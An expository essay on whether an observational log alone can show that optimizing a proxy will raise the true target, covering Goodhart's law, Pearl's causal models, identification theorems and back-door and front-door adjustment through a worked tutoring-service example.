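# Whether optimizing a proxy will move the true target, judged from observational logs alone

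## Proxies, targets and what a log records

A proxy is a measure that people pursue in place of a target, which is what they want but find harder to measure. Schools track test scores as a proxy for learning, and websites count clicks as a proxy for satisfaction. Medical researchers call some of their proxies surrogates, and AI developers build proxies called reward models, which score a system's outputs as a stand-in for human approval. People usually notice that a proxy and its target move together before they start trying to change the proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes", a remark now called Goodhart's law.

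The warning is of limited use to someone deciding whether to optimize the proxy. They often have no experiment to consult, only a log of what happened under past behaviour. The question is whether that log can show, before anyone acts, that raising the proxy will raise the target.

Take a tutoring service that sets weekly exercises and wants its students to pass an exam at the end of term. For each student it records whether the student completed the exercises (the proxy, M) and whether the student passed (the target, G). Half of the students complete the exercises. Of those, 78% pass, against 42% of the rest. For a thousand students the log comes to this:

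| | Passed | Failed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the exercises | 390 | 110 | 500 |
| Did not complete them | 210 | 290 | 500 |
| All | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

A gap of 36 percentage points is large, and the service would like to make use of it. If every student completed the exercises and then passed at the completers' rate, the overall pass rate would rise from 60% to 78%. But the table would be the same if the exercises taught nothing and the students who finished them would have passed anyway.

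### What "optimizing the proxy" can mean

Much of the confusion about proxies arises because "optimizing a proxy" can mean selecting cases where the proxy M is high, setting M directly, or taking some action that happens to raise M.

Selection is the easy case. Suppose the service has to nominate students, before the exam, for an advanced course that will admit only those who pass. Nominating the completers is sensible, and about 78% of them will get in. It doesn't matter why completers do better, because the service is choosing among students without changing them.

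Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a decision of this kind to taking an umbrella, as opposed to paying for a rain dance. Both decisions turn on rain, but only the dance is worth paying for if it causes rain. They write the payoff as π(X₀, Y), where X₀ is the decision and Y the outcome, and split the effect of changing the decision in two:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

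The first term depends on the level of Y, which one has to predict. The second contains the causal effect of the decision on Y. Carrying an umbrella does not affect rain, so in that case the second term is zero and a good forecast is enough.

Their real case is hip and knee replacement among older Americans. Recovery is painful and takes months, so the operation is wasted on a patient who dies soon afterwards. They fitted a model to the insurance records of 65,395 patients and tested it on 32,695 others. About 4% of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but among the 5% whom the model ranked as riskiest, about 36% did. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself may cause some of those. For the later deaths, prediction was enough only if surgery does not change who dies in those months.

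For selection, the accuracy of the tutoring log's estimate is limited only by the log's size. With 500 completers, the 78% has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 74% to 82%. A log a hundred times larger would make the interval ten times narrower. This assumes that next year's students resemble last year's and don't find out that completing the exercises gets them into the advanced course. If they found out, some would complete the exercises for that reason alone, and the service would be changing students' behavior as well as selecting among them.

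If the service instead sets M directly, it makes the students who would have skipped the exercises do them and changes nothing else. The 78% describes students who chose to complete the exercises. The intervention would change the behaviour of the other 500, and the log contains no case of one of them completing the exercises and then sitting the exam. A larger log of the same sort would not contain any such cases either.

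In practice, a tutoring service cannot set M directly. It can send reminders, pay students, have a tutor telephone them, or make the exercises shorter. Each of these may raise completion, but may also have other effects. Shorter exercises probably teach less, and a telephone call might help a student who never opens the exercises. Suppose that halving the exercises raises completion from 50% to 70%. Applying the old pass rates to the new proportions gives 0.7 × 78% + 0.3 × 42% = 67.2%, a gain of about seven points. That forecast assumes that the extra completers will pass as often as the old ones did, and that half-length exercises are worth as much as full-length ones. The log has no data on the second assumption, because no student in it did a half-length exercise.

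### Causal models and the do-operator

The standard vocabulary for separating these questions comes largely from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model, as Pearl defines it in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), consists of background variables that represent factors outside the model, a probability distribution over them, variables inside the model, and a function for each inside variable that determines its value from its causes. The causal graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its causes.

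For the tutoring service, let C be the amount of free time a student has that term. A simple model is

M = f_M(C, U_M)

G = f_G(M, C, U_G)

where U_M and U_G cover everything else that bears on completing and on passing, luck included. Free time makes students more likely to finish the exercises, and it also gives them more hours to revise. C is therefore a confounder: a common cause of M and G, which makes the two move together even if neither affects the other. If the exercises are useless, f_G simply ignores M, and the graph has no arrow from M to G.

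The expression do(M=1) stands for a change to this model. One deletes the equation for M, writes M = 1 in its place, and leaves the equation for G and the distribution of the background factors alone. The pass rate in the altered model is P(G=1 | do(M=1)), while the figure of 78% in the log is P(G=1 | M=1). If U_M and U_G are independent of each other and of C, the two quantities work out as

P(G=1 | M=1) = Σ_c P(G=1 | M=1, C=c) · P(C=c | M=1)

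P(G=1 | do(M=1)) = Σ_c P(G=1 | M=1, C=c) · P(C=c)

The observed and interventional figures average the same pass rates, one for each level of free time, but weight them differently. The observed figure weights each rate by the share of completers with that much free time, and the interventional figure by the share of all students with that much. If completers have more free time than students in general, and free time helps students pass, the observed figure overestimates the pass rate we would see if everyone completed. The service did not record free time, so it can compute only the observed figure.

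An action that raises M is another variable in the graph, with an arrow into M and possibly another directly into G. Epidemiologists have long disputed how to treat that second arrow. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that "the effect of obesity on mortality" has no definite meaning, because different ways of changing a person's body mass index may lead to different risks of death even when they produce the same index. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, answers that do(X=x) describes an idealised, minimal change to X, without specifying how the change is made. The effect of this change is as well defined as the effect of tyre pressure on a bumpy ride, although nobody can change the pressure without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of gas. Pearl adds that such an effect is worth knowing because it carries over from one setting to another. For example, if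 smoking had no effect on cancer, we could conclude that a cigarette tax would not reduce cancer either.

Pearl's argument about meaning is the stronger one, with a reservation that Pearl partly concedes. Body mass index is a coarse measure, and obesity would ideally be described by a list of many factors. "Completed the exercises" is similarly coarse. It covers both working through them and copying them from a friend, and unless the model distinguishes the two, do(M=1) does not specify which one the student is supposed to do. Hernán and Taubman are closer to right about what a decision-maker needs. The effect of smoking on cancer can be used to infer the effect of the tax only if the tax affects cancer only through smoking. The service has to choose between reminders and shorter exercises, which may differ considerably in how they affect the outcome other than through completion.

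*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students used the Khan Academy platform with its AI tutor during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Assigning students to the software raised their mathematics scores by between 0.06 and 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The implied gain for students who took an active part all year was roughly twice as large, at 0.14. The smaller figure is the effect of an action, assigning the software, while the larger one is closer to the effect of setting M. Deriving the larger figure from the smaller generally requires assuming that assignment changes scores only by changing participation.

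That assumption would be harder to defend in the 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India, that Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*. The programme was meant to raise the quality of students' time on the platform as well as the quantity, so a count of minutes or exercises would miss part of what it changed.

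### Identifying a quantity and estimating it

A statistician who says that the log cannot give P(G=1 | do(M=1)) means that even an endless log would not determine it. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, separated this problem from a shortage of data by supposing that the analyst already knows the exact probability distribution of the observations and asking what remains unknown.

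Koopmans's example was a market in which price p and quantity q settle where supply meets demand:

q + αp + ε = u (demand)

q + γp + η = v (supply)

Here u and v are unobserved shifts in the two schedules. Suppose we add two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation and call the sum the demand equation. It has the right form, and every price and quantity that fits the true equations also fits this false one. If we replace the supply equation with a similar mixture, no number of observations can distinguish the false pair from the true pair. Outside knowledge can help distinguish them. If rainfall affects the supply of a crop but does not directly affect demand for it, mixing the two equations puts rainfall in the supposed demand equation, where it does not belong. We can therefore rule out the mixtures and recover the true demand equation.

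Pearl's definition generalizes this. A causal quantity is identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of data also give the same value for the quantity. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, a paper of September 2026, explains that identification always depends on the target quantity, the observed distribution and the assumptions together. The pass rate among completers is identifiable from the tutoring log with no causal assumptions, because it is a feature of the observed distribution. The pass rate under do(M=1) and the pass rate after the service shortens its exercises cannot be identified from the log without causal assumptions.

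Estimation follows identification, and means computing the identified quantity from a finite sample and stating how uncertain the result is. More data of the same kind can make an estimate more precise, but Manski (2022) writes in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that it cannot solve an identification problem, which requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. A service with records on ten million students would know the 36-point gap to within a small fraction of a point, but would be no closer to knowing how much of it the exercises cause.

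Identification also seems to be the harder step to do well. In *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) gave a language model 174 causal questions drawn from published studies and textbooks, and graded the research design separately from the arithmetic. The model named the right general strategy in 81% of cases, but got every detail of the design right, including which variables to adjust for, in only 38%.

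### The causal variety of Goodhart's law

The tutoring service's problem is an example of the causal variety of Goodhart's law. In this variety, proxy and target are correlated for some reason other than the proxy's effect on the target, so intervening to raise the proxy may fail to raise the target. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2017 that the law covers at least four mechanisms, including this one. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes them in more detail, using M for the metric and G for the goal.

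The other varieties can make a proxy fail even when the assumed causal relationship is correct. The regressional variety arises because a proxy is the target plus some noise, so selecting for high scores partly selects for lucky noise. In the extremal variety, optimization pushes the proxy to values where the old relationship no longer holds, as might happen if students did forty hours of exercises a week. The adversarial variety requires another agent with different aims, such as a student who sells completed exercises to classmates.

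According to Manheim and Garrabrant, selection alone can produce regressional and extremal failures, but a causal failure requires somebody to change the system. They divide causal failures by where the change happens. Somebody may act on a shared cause of the proxy and the target, as when a teacher trains general test-taking skills and students' scores on two tests then agree less than before. Somebody may act on a link in the causal chain from the target to the proxy. Or somebody may alter the metric itself, as when a teacher changes the grades. The tutoring service could alter its metric by marking every student "complete" in its database, which would not change any exam result.

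*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant, objects that the grouping's adversarial category is too broad to be of much use, and that its regressional category does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force. Selecting on a noisy measure gives results that fall short of what the measure suggested, but the relationship between measure and target has not collapsed, and choosing the students with the highest scores is still better than choosing at random.

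A related difficulty that matters more for the service is that the target can rise even when its statistical relationship with the proxy collapses, which is how Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect. They say of the teacher who trains test-taking that the weaker correlation does not imply a worse outcome. Suppose that the exercises teach what the exam covers, and that the service gets every student to complete them. More students then pass the exam, but M is the same for everybody and no longer helps to predict who will pass.

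## Why one log fits opposite answers

The tutoring service could have ended up with the same log whether its exercises help students, make no difference or do harm.

### Three worlds behind the same table

In world A, the exercises work. Whether a student completes them is pure chance, with even odds. Completers pass with probability 78% and the others with probability 42%, so among a thousand students, 390 of the 500 completers pass and 210 of the other 500 do. The exercises cause the whole 36-point gap.

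In world B, the exercises do nothing and motivation explains the whole pattern. Half of the students are motivated. A motivated student completes the exercises with probability 80% and passes with probability 90%, whether or not he or she completes them. For an unmotivated student the figures are 20% and 30%. The 500 completers are therefore 400 motivated students and 100 unmotivated ones, and among the 500 others the numbers are reversed:

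Passes among completers: 400 × 0.90 + 100 × 0.30 = 360 + 30 = 390

Passes among the others: 100 × 0.90 + 400 × 0.30 = 90 + 120 = 210

In world C, the exercises do harm. Perhaps they take up evenings that students would otherwise spend on old exam papers, and students who are already behind lose the most. Motivation affects completion exactly as in world B, but motivated students pass 95% of the time if they complete the exercises and 98% if they don't. For unmotivated students, the rates are 10% and 28%.

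Passes among completers: 400 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.10 = 380 + 10 = 390

Passes among the others: 100 × 0.98 + 400 × 0.28 = 98 + 112 = 210

If every student in world C completed the exercises, the pass rate would be 52.5%, the average of 95% and 10%. If none did, it would be 63%, the average of 98% and 28%. Completing the exercises therefore lowers the overall pass rate by 10.5 points, and it lowers the chances of both kinds of student. Yet completers pass almost twice as often as the others, because most completers are motivated.

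| | A: exercises help | B: exercises do nothing | C: exercises harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completers who pass | 390 of 500 | 390 of 500 | 390 of 500 |
| Non-completers who pass | 210 of 500 | 210 of 500 | 210 of 500 |
| Non-completers who would pass if made to complete | 390 of 500 | 210 of 500 | 135 of 500 |
| Pass rate if everybody completes | 78% | 60% | 52.5% |
| Pass rate if nobody completes | 42% | 60% | 63% |
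| Effect of completion | +36 points | 0 | −10.5 points |

The log contains only the first two rows, and a service deciding whether to make the exercises compulsory needs the third.

We can easily construct more such worlds. Once we fix how motivation affects completion, there are four unknown pass rates, one for each combination of motivation and completion. The log gives us only two equations. The pass rates of motivated and unmotivated completers, weighted 80 to 20, must average 78%, and those of motivated and unmotivated non-completers, weighted 20 to 80, must average 42%. Any four rates that satisfy both equations fit the log. If the service had recorded motivation, it could compare completers with equally motivated non-completers, and the results would differ among the three worlds.

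In a medical example from Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, the log makes the worse of two treatments look better. Patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth and treatment 1 to everybody else. Patients younger than 0.4 recover under treatment 0, and those younger than 0.4 − Δ recover under treatment 1, where Δ is between 0 and 0.4. Treatment 0 is better whatever Δ is. If Δ = 0.2, giving everyone treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients, and giving everyone treatment 1 would cure 20%. But in the log, a quarter of the patients on treatment 1 recovered and nobody on treatment 0 did, because only the oldest patients received it. An analyst who doesn't know the patients' ages would recommend treatment 1.

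### The causal hierarchy theorem

These examples are typical of causal models. Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved this in the causal hierarchy theorem, which divides what a structural causal model implies into three layers. The observational layer is the distribution of the log, and the interventional layer contains the results of every possible intervention. The counterfactual layer covers questions about the same individual under different conditions, such as how many students would pass if they completed the exercises but fail if they didn't.

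*Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) states the theorem formally. A higher layer "collapses" to a lower one, relative to the true model, if every model that matches the true one on the lower layer also matches it on the higher. The models for which this happens form a set of measure zero. In that sense, for almost all models, a complete log does not determine the effects of interventions, and the results of every intervention do not determine the counterfactuals.

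"Measure zero" is meant here in the sense that a line has zero area. A dart that lands at random on a square will almost surely miss any particular line across it. Similarly, if we pick a causal model's probabilities at random from a smooth distribution, the model's log will almost surely not determine the effects of interventions.

For the step from a log to interventions, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that every log is compatible with at least two models that predict different results for some intervention. It matters that there are no exceptions, because real mechanisms aren't picked at random, and even rare exceptions could be the models we tend to meet. The result holds even when we know the order in which the variables occur, so knowing that the exam comes after the exercises doesn't help the service.

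Their proof starts from a model in which no variable affects any other and the background factors alone generate the log. In such a tutoring service, each student would get the same exam result with or without the exercises, as in world B. The proof then changes the results that some students would have had under the condition they did not experience. For example, 290 students skipped the exercises and failed. If we suppose that all of them would have passed had the service made them complete the exercises, the log stays the same, because none of them did, but the pass rate under do(M=1) rises from 60% to 89%. If we suppose instead that the 210 students who skipped the exercises and passed would have failed if made to complete them, the rate falls to 39%. Every model that fits the log gives a rate between these two figures, so the log narrows the rate only to a wide range. Milder changes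 of the same kind turn world B into worlds A and C.

The topological version of the theorem concerns the step from interventions to counterfactuals. It has exceptions, for example when nothing in the model is random. Ibeling and Icard prove that these exceptions form a "meager" set, which means they are negligible in a sense that does not require choosing a measure. A meager set contains no open set of models, and open sets correspond to the hypotheses that a statistical test could verify with unlimited data. So even someone who could run every experiment could not verify that the true model was one of the exceptions.

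Both theorems are about the class of all causal models, so an analyst with good reason to rule some out may be able to get an answer from the log. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this is "no causes in, no causes out". Neither theorem indicates how wrong a naive reading of a particular log will be, and in world A that reading is exactly right.

A more powerful learning method doesn't remove this ambiguity. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) define a family of neural networks that can reproduce any structural causal model with discrete variables, including its interventions and counterfactuals. They prove that the hierarchy theorem applies to this family too. Many networks can fit the same log perfectly, and training on that log gives no reason to prefer those that predict interventions correctly.

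*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the resulting error, even when the learner knows which variables directly affect which and only has to work out how. Some combinations of causes never occur in the log, so several models fit it equally well. If two of these models disagree on a fraction d of the possible interventions, then for any learning method there is a possible truth under which the method's expected error is at least d/2. This bound depends on which combinations appear in the log, not how often, so more records of the same combinations don't lower it.

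They also trained image-recognition networks on 60,000 pictures of three digits in which the ink colour tracked the size of the number. The networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, however, the networks disagreed with labels based on the digits' shapes in 26% of cases, and labels based on ink colour disagreed with the shape labels equally often. The researchers then needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to identify what a network was responding to, provided the true answer was among the candidates they had listed.

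### Testing whether the proxy causes the target

Garrabrant's proposal of the causal variety of Goodhart's law came with advice to use statistical methods to infer how the variables affect one another, and to check that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on it. Such methods, known as causal discovery, look for patterns of dependence and independence in a log and keep the causal graphs that could have produced them.

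They rely on two assumptions, which Kennaway (2015) sums up as slogans in *When causation does not imply correlation*. The Markov condition is "no correlation without causation", meaning the graph includes whatever produces the dependences among the variables. Faithfulness is "no causation without correlation", meaning any independence between two variables comes from the shape of the graph, not from effects along different paths happening to cancel.

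Even when both assumptions hold, many graphs imply the same pattern. If attendance affects completion and completion affects passing, then attendance and passing are related overall but independent among students with the same completion record. The same is true if completion affects both attendance and passing, or if passing affects completion and completion affects attendance. Statisticians call these graphs Markov equivalent, and tests of independence cannot distinguish them. The pattern is different if attendance and passing both affect completion, since the two are then independent overall but related among students who completed.

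A log of only completion and passing leaves hardly anything to test. An arrow in either direction or a confounder would explain why the two are dependent. The timing of the exam rules out an arrow from passing to completion, but worlds A, B and C all still fit the log.

A third column in the log can help. Suppose the service sent reminders to half of its students, regardless of motivation. In world B, suppose reminders raise completion from 70% to 90% among motivated students and from 10% to 30% among the others, which keeps the overall rates at 80% and 20%. The 300 completers who got a reminder include 225 motivated students and pass at a rate of 75%. The 200 who completed without one include 175 motivated students and pass at a rate of 82.5%. Unmotivated students needed the reminder more, so completing without one is a sign of motivation. In world A there is no hidden motivation, and completers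 pass at a rate of 78% with or without a reminder. The service could therefore compare the pass rates of completers with and without reminders and, if it found no gap, conclude that there was no confounder.

That conclusion depends on faithfulness. If reminders also directly helped students pass, for instance by mentioning the exam date, that help might offset the 7.5-point gap and make world B look like world A. An exact offset would be very unlikely, but a near one causes almost as much trouble. If the direct help left a gap of a tenth of a point, faithfulness would hold, but the service would need several million students to detect it.

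James Robins, Richard Scheines, Peter Spirtes and Larry Wasserman formalized this difficulty in a 2003 theorem that allows for unrecorded confounders and assumes faithfulness and a known time order. Under these conditions, some tests for a causal effect are pointwise consistent, meaning that in any given world the chance of a wrong verdict goes to zero as the log grows. But no test is uniformly consistent. However large the log, some faithful worlds come so close to cancellation that the test still has a substantial chance of getting them wrong, and the analyst cannot know in advance how large a log would be enough. Confidence intervals for the size of the effect have the same problem.

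Defenders of causal discovery can reply that independence tests use only part of the information in a log. Shohei Shimizu and colleagues showed in 2006 that if every effect is linear and the random disturbances are not Gaussian (bell-shaped), we can recover the direction of the arrows. Suppose that hours of practice are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and that a student's score is the hours plus a random number spread evenly between 0 and 10. For any given number of hours, the score varies over a range of 10. But students who scored 10 may have practiced anywhere from 0 to 10 hours, while those who scored 19 must have practiced between 9 and 10. The random variation is therefore constant when we predict score from hours but not when we predict hours from score, which identifies hours as the cause. If the variables were Gaussian, the variation would be constant in both directions, so it would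 not distinguish cause from effect.

As Ibeling and Icard note, this method works for Markovian models, in which the disturbances are independent. An unrecorded confounder breaks that condition, and the tutoring service is trying to find out whether there is one. The method would also need continuous measures, and the service has only a yes or no for each student. It is more useful for deciding which of two variables affects the other when there is already reason to think that nothing else affects both.

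David Manheim, Garrabrant's co-author on the 2018 paper, thinks nobody can follow the advice to check first. Manheim argues that we cannot infer causal structure well even from randomised trials, unless they test every combination of factors, and that better AI will not change this because the task is computationally hard and needs a lot of data. Acting on a system can also change the structure we inferred, as when farmers kill the birds that eat their crops and then find that the birds had been eating insects as well. Someone replied that a well-designed AI would allow for the risk and act conservatively when it was high. But Manheim argues that any estimate of how much harm an action could do comes from the same causal model, which may be mistaken.

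Manheim's conclusion is sound for a decision based on a log, though some of the reasons are weaker than others. A randomised trial of reminders measures their average effect on the students in the trial without testing any other factor. The computational argument holds only in part. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether some intervention within a set cost limit would distinguish two causal models is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem becomes tractable, though, if one limits how many variables an intervention changes at once. Unlimited computing power would also make worlds A, B and C no easier for the tutoring service to tell apart. Garrabrant was right about what needs checking, but the statistical methods can check it only with assumptions that the log doesn't establish.

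### A strong cause with no correlation

The tutoring log shows a large correlation that may have no effect behind it. A large effect can also produce almost no correlation, and a thermostat is the standard example. When the weather turns cold, the thermostat turns up the heating, and the room stays at about the same temperature. A winter's log would therefore show almost no relationship between heating and room temperature, although the room would freeze without the heating.

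Kennaway simulated a simple controller of this type. Let P be the temperature of the room, R the temperature the owner has set, O the heating output and D the influence of the weather. The controller follows two equations:

rate of change of O = k(R − P)

P = O + D

The heating increases while the room is too cold, at a rate that depends on k. With a fixed setting and randomly varying weather, the correlation between heating and room temperature was 0.002, although each directly affects the other. The correlation between heating and weather was −0.999, even though the weather affects the heating only through room temperature. Weather and room temperature had a correlation of 0.043, within the range that Kennaway attributes to chance.

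This is a failure of faithfulness. Such failures have measure zero under any smooth distribution over a graph's parameters, but they are common in practice because engineers build controllers, and evolution has shaped bodies, to cancel disturbances. Changing the controller's settings or collecting more data does not remove the problem, and a subtler statistic than correlation doesn't always help. In another of Kennaway's examples, a varying voltage drives the current through a capacitor. If readings are taken far enough apart, the voltage at any moment carries practically no information of any kind about the current.

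Similarly, if the tutoring service gave students who were falling behind just enough extra exercises to bring them up to standard, the log would show little relationship between exercises and results. If the service dropped the exercises on that evidence, those students would do worse on the next exam.

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the idea of feedback to optimization. Its example is the Watt governor, a device that adjusts an engine's steam supply to match demand. Someone optimizing a proxy also uses feedback, trying to make each improvement in the proxy match an improvement in the target. The talk's thesis is that optimization stops being useful when proposed improvements in the proxy no longer match improvements in the target, and that an analysis of Goodhart effects should examine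 this matching rather than the correlation between the two. This standard is harder to meet with only a log, because the matching concerns changes that the optimizer proposes, perhaps late in the process, and a log made beforehand may contain nothing like them.

### Incentives and agents that adapt

A service that rewards students for completing exercises lets them choose how to respond. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) analyse decisions of this kind in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, using the example of a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who find out will contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the policy improves applicants. If good engineers simply tend to contribute, the policy only encourages gaming, which raises applicants' scores but not their ability.

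Anyone who can reliably design incentives for improvement can also work out the direction of causal arrows. The proof starts with two variables that we know are directly linked, without knowing which affects the other. We call one of them the target, and suppose that people can change the other without effort but can't change anything else. Then we ask the designer for a scoring rule that raises the target. If the variable people can change affects the target, such a rule exists. If the arrow runs the other way, no rule can work, and the designer has to report failure. Either reply reveals the direction, so asking once for each link gives the direction of every arrow in the graph. The proof assumes that wherever there is an arrow, some change to the cause would raise the average value of the effect.

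A log does not generally determine which variables cause which, so no method can solve every incentive problem of this kind from a log alone. Miller and colleagues add that their results "are not hardness results per se". Incentive design faces the same obstacle as the rest of causal inference and no additional one.

It might seem to follow that a company should reward only the causes of what it wants. Their Example 3.1 shows otherwise. Let X be practice, Y skill and Z open-source contributions, with

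X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y, Z = Y + U_Z

where the U terms are independent Gaussian noise. Contributions do not affect skill. The company nonetheless rewards applicants by one unit for each unit of Z. An applicant who changes practice by a and contributions by b pays a cost of

½C₁₁a² + C₁₂ab + ½C₂₂b²

where the authors scale the numbers so that C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. The applicant's best response is to change contributions by C₁₁ and practice by −C₁₂. Skill moves with practice, so it also changes by −C₁₂.

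If C₁₂ is −0.5, practising makes contributing easier, so applicants do more of both and average skill rises by 0.5. If C₁₂ is +0.5, the two compete for applicants' time, so applicants practise less and average skill falls by 0.5. The log from before the company introduced the reward is the same in both cases, and so is the causal graph of practice, skill and contributions. The company could not use even a correct causal model of those three variables to decide whether to reward contributions, because the answer depends on how hard it is for people to change their behaviour.

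Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a related result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They consider an AI agent that makes good decisions across a large set of shifts in its environment, each produced by intervening on some of the variables. They show that, for almost all decision tasks, one can reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities from the agent's choices alone. To do this, one mixes two shifts in varying proportions and finds the mixture at which the agent changes its decision. Each such mixture gives information about the unknown probabilities, and enough of them determine the model. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible ones, the error in the reconstruction is roughly proportional to the shortfall.

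"Almost all" again excludes a set of measure zero, which includes tasks where a variable affects how much the outcome varies but not its average. More importantly, the agent's decision must not influence the part of the environment that determines its payoff. This condition allows forecasting next year's pass rate after a school has made the exercises compulsory, as long as the forecast changes nothing. It rules out deciding whether to make them compulsory, because that decision affects the results through what the students do.

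The theorem also does not explain how an agent could acquire its causal model. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can adapt to such shifts only if its training data allow it to identify the relevant causal relationships. An agent trained only on the tutoring log could perfectly predict the pass rates of this year's completers and non-completers, but it would have no basis for choosing among 78%, 60% and 52.5% when forecasting the pass rate for a year in which everyone must complete the exercises.

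## Assumptions under which a log gives the answer

The tutoring service can work out the effect of its exercises from a log if it also knows enough about how the log was produced. Several kinds of knowledge are enough, and each gives a formula that uses only recorded quantities. They differ in what the service has to assume and in how much of that the service can check against the data.

### Adjusting for a common cause

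The most familiar method is to record the confounder and compare students who are alike in it. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, states when this works. A back-door path is a chain of arrows between M and G, in whatever directions, that starts with an arrow into M. If H is motivation, M ← H → G is such a path. A set of recorded variables meets the back-door criterion if M affects none of them and together they block every back-door path. The weighting formula given earlier for free time then holds, with H standing for the whole set:

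P(g | do(m)) = Σ_h P(g | m, h) · P(h)

Suppose the service had recorded motivation in world C, where the exercises do harm:

| | Completers who passed | Non-completers who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | 380 of 400 (95%) | 98 of 100 (98%) |
| Unmotivated | 10 of 100 (10%) | 112 of 400 (28%) |

Half of all students are motivated, so the formula weights the two rows equally. The result is −10.5 points, the true effect in world C, whereas the raw comparison gave +36.

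An analyst can check in the log whether both kinds of student occur among completers and non-completers, as the formula requires. But the log can't rule out confounders other than motivation, such as possible help from parents, because the table would look the same with or without them. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) cites large advertising experiments at Facebook as evidence that bias is likely to persist after analysts adjust for the recorded variables.

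Adjusting for every column in the log can bias the estimate, so we need the causal graph to choose which columns to adjust for. Adjusting for a common cause removes the correlation it creates, but adjusting for a common effect creates a correlation along a path that had none. Suppose the exercises have no effect, a random half of students complete them, and 60% of students pass either way. After the exam, 90% of students who completed the exercises or passed renew their subscriptions, against 30% of those who did neither. Among those who renew, 60% of completers and 82% of non-completers passed, because non-completers are more likely to renew if they passed. Among those who leave, the figures are 60% and 18%. Renewers make up 78% of students, so adjusting for renewal gives a pass rate of 60% with the exercises and 67.7% without, and the exercises wrongly appear to lower the pass rate by 7.7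 points.

Adjusting only for variables recorded before the exercises can still introduce bias. A placement test might reflect both parental pressure, which also makes students complete exercises, and aptitude, which also helps them pass. Adjusting for the test would then link completion to aptitude. In one of Pearl's diagrams, a variable is a common cause on one path and a common effect on another. Adjusting for that variable alone leaves a bias, but also adjusting for either of two others removes the bias.

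### Recording the mechanism

A service that cannot record motivation may be able to record how the exercises work. Suppose they help only by unlocking worked solutions to old exam papers. The software unlocks these for 90% of completers and, through a random glitch, for 10% of other students. Let K be whether a student got the solutions. The graph is M → K → G, with unrecorded motivation still affecting both M and G. The following pass rates are consistent with the original log:

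| | Got the solutions | Did not get them |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 81% | 51% |
| Did not complete | 69% | 39% |

Nothing confounds completing the exercises and getting the solutions, so completion raises the chance of getting them from 10% to 90%. The only back-door path from the solutions to passing is K ← M ← H → G, and adjusting for completion blocks it. If everybody got the solutions, 0.5 × 81% + 0.5 × 69% = 75% would pass, and if nobody did, 0.5 × 51% + 0.5 × 39% = 45% would. Combining these steps, 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 45% = 72% would pass if everybody completed the exercises and 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 45% = 48% if nobody did, so the effect of completion is 24 points, two-thirds of the raw gap.

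Pearl calls this front-door adjustment. The general formula is

P(g | do(m)) = Σ_k P(k | m) Σ_m′ P(g | m′, k) · P(m′)

To derive it, start with an expression that includes the hidden cause:

P(g | do(m)) = Σ_k P(k | m) Σ_h P(g | k, h) · P(h)

P(h) equals Σ_m′ P(h | m′) · P(m′). Motivation affects the solutions only through completion, so P(h | m′) = P(h | m′, k). Once the solutions and motivation are known, completion gives no further information about passing, so P(g | k, h) = P(g | m′, k, h). Summing over h then leaves P(g | m′, k), which does not involve the hidden cause.

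The method depends mainly on two assumptions, that M affects G only through K and that no hidden cause affects K together with M or G. In Pearl's example of smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, the method works only if smoking causes cancer through tar alone. The service can check that some completers lack the solutions and some non-completers have them, but little else, because any log of these three columns fits the graph. The assumptions would also be harder to defend for a less artificial mechanism. If K were a quiz on the material, motivated students would probably do better whether or not they had completed the exercises, and the formula would give a wrong answer.

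When the assumptions hold, the service also learns from the log that giving everybody the solutions directly would raise the pass rate to 75%, three points more than raising the proxy by making the exercises compulsory.

### Using an event that moved the proxy

Some logs contain an event that changed M for reasons unrelated to the students. For example, the exercise site might have kept failing for half of them, depending on which server held their accounts. According to Sood and Shah in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, such an event, called an instrument, must affect M, affect G only through M, and share no hidden causes with G.

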